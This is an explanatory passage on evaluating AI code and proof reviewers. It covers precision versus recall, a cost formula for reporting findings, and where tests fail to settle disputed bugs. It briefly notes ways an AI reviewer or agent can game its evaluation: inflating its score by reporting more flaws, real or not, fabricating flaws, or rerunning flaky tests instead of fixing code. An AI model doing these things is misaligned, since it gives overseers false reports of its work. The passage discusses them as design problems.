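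These reviews covered only a few changes, and paddo calls the numbers rough. Claude had also mostly missed the reported bugs itself, and whatever made it miss a bug could also make it reject the report. Some of the 25% may be real flaws that Claude wrongly dismissed. Running a test for each disputed bug would settle many of these cases without relying on Claude's judgment.

According to paddo's summary, Anthropic also turns each past incident into a test case for its reviewer and keeps a change to the reviewer only if it raises the score. These cases test whether the reviewer misses flaws, because an incident usually involves a bug that got through. Unless the tests also include sound code changes, a reviewer could raise its score by reporting more flaws, real or not.

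### When is a finding worth reporting?

Trębacz and colleagues put precision ahead of recall. Programmers stop using a reviewer that is slow or noisy, and then it catches nothing. They therefore accepted somewhat lower recall in return for fewer false alarms, and they express the value of reporting a finding as

$$P \times S - V - (1 - P) \times F$$

Here *P* is the chance that the finding is correct, *S* is what catching the bug saves, *V* is the cost of having a person check the finding, and *F* is the harm done by a false alarm. The finding is worth reporting when this value is above zero, which means that

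$$P > \frac{V + F}{S + F}$$

Suppose checking a finding takes 10 minutes and a false one wastes another 20. A bug that would waste two hours later is worth reporting if it has more than a 21% chance of being real. For a bug that would waste only 20 minutes, the chance has to be above 75%. This is one reason to use a stricter threshold for minor complaints.

A reproduced failure makes a finding more likely to be correct and quicker to check. If a failing test reduces the checking time from 10 minutes to 2, the threshold for the minor bug falls from 75% to 55%. Even without running a test, a reviewer can reduce the checking time by giving exact evidence. Anthropic suggests that teams require a file and line number for any claim about what code does, because a reviewer may otherwise guess from a function's name.

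Trębacz and colleagues recommend the opposite priority when a verifier supplies rewards for training a code generator. They want that verifier to catch as many possible mistakes as it can, even if it is somewhat oversensitive. DeepSeek instead added a penalty for fabricated flaws. The two positions are partly compatible, because OpenAI's training checks can use extra information about the task, which should make some false alarms easier to avoid.

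To test how much a reviewer catches with less computing time, they used bugs that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed. Even with little time, the new reviewer found a large share of the serious ones, and extra time mostly reduced false alarms. But the test didn't include bugs that the earlier reviewer and the human programmers had all missed, so true recall could be much lower than the reported figures. If the new reviewer reported something that wasn't on the list, a person still had to decide whether it was real.

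### What a test can't settle

A test can confirm a failure that is irrelevant in practice. `average_order([])` crashes, but if the report skips days without orders, the function never receives an empty list and the crash may not matter. The test also doesn't show how severe the failure is, so someone has to decide whether the program can reach it and what harm it would do.

A test written by the critic may repeat the critic's mistake. Suppose the critic's test requires `average_order([])` to return 0, and the test fails. The shop may want the report to show "no orders" instead, because an average of 0 would suggest that customers had placed orders worth nothing. The failure shows that the code doesn't do what the critic expected, but not that the expectation is right. An explicit specification can show whether it is, and so can an older version of the program if its behaviour was correct.

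Some tests are flaky, meaning they can pass on one run and fail on the next even though the code hasn't changed. Osmani warns that flaky tests teach an agent to rerun them instead of fixing the code. For a meta-verifier, a test that fails at random could seem to confirm a bug that doesn't exist. Running the test several times helps, as does running it on a version of the code without the alleged bug, where it should pass.

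Failing to reproduce a bug doesn't prove that it isn't there. One bug in paddo's logs counted a refund twice after a payment service timed out, and a test with a working connection would never trigger it. Other bugs appear only by chance. If a bug appears in 1 run out of 200, there is a 61% chance that 100 runs will all pass, and it takes about 600 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Osmani notes that unit tests, which check small parts of a program separately, can all pass while the feature as a whole is broken. Deleting every finding that a quick test fails to confirm would therefore dismiss some real flaws, probably those hardest to find by other means.

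Flaws in proofs are also harder to test because a flawed argument can lead to a true conclusion. The sum of two odd integers is always even, so a critic can't refute the odd-integers proof with a counterexample to the theorem. It needs a counterexample to the faulty step, such as 3 and 7, which contradict step 1. But if a proof states a true intermediate result without justifying it, there may be no counterexample to any of its statements.

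Unjustified leaps were the most common error in the invalid proofs that GPT-5.5-xhigh accepted in Kong and colleagues' benchmark. A critic can report them using Marro and colleagues' obscurity claims, but then a judge has to decide how much explanation is enough. If a system accepted only counterexamples and failing tests, its critics could not report many of these errors.
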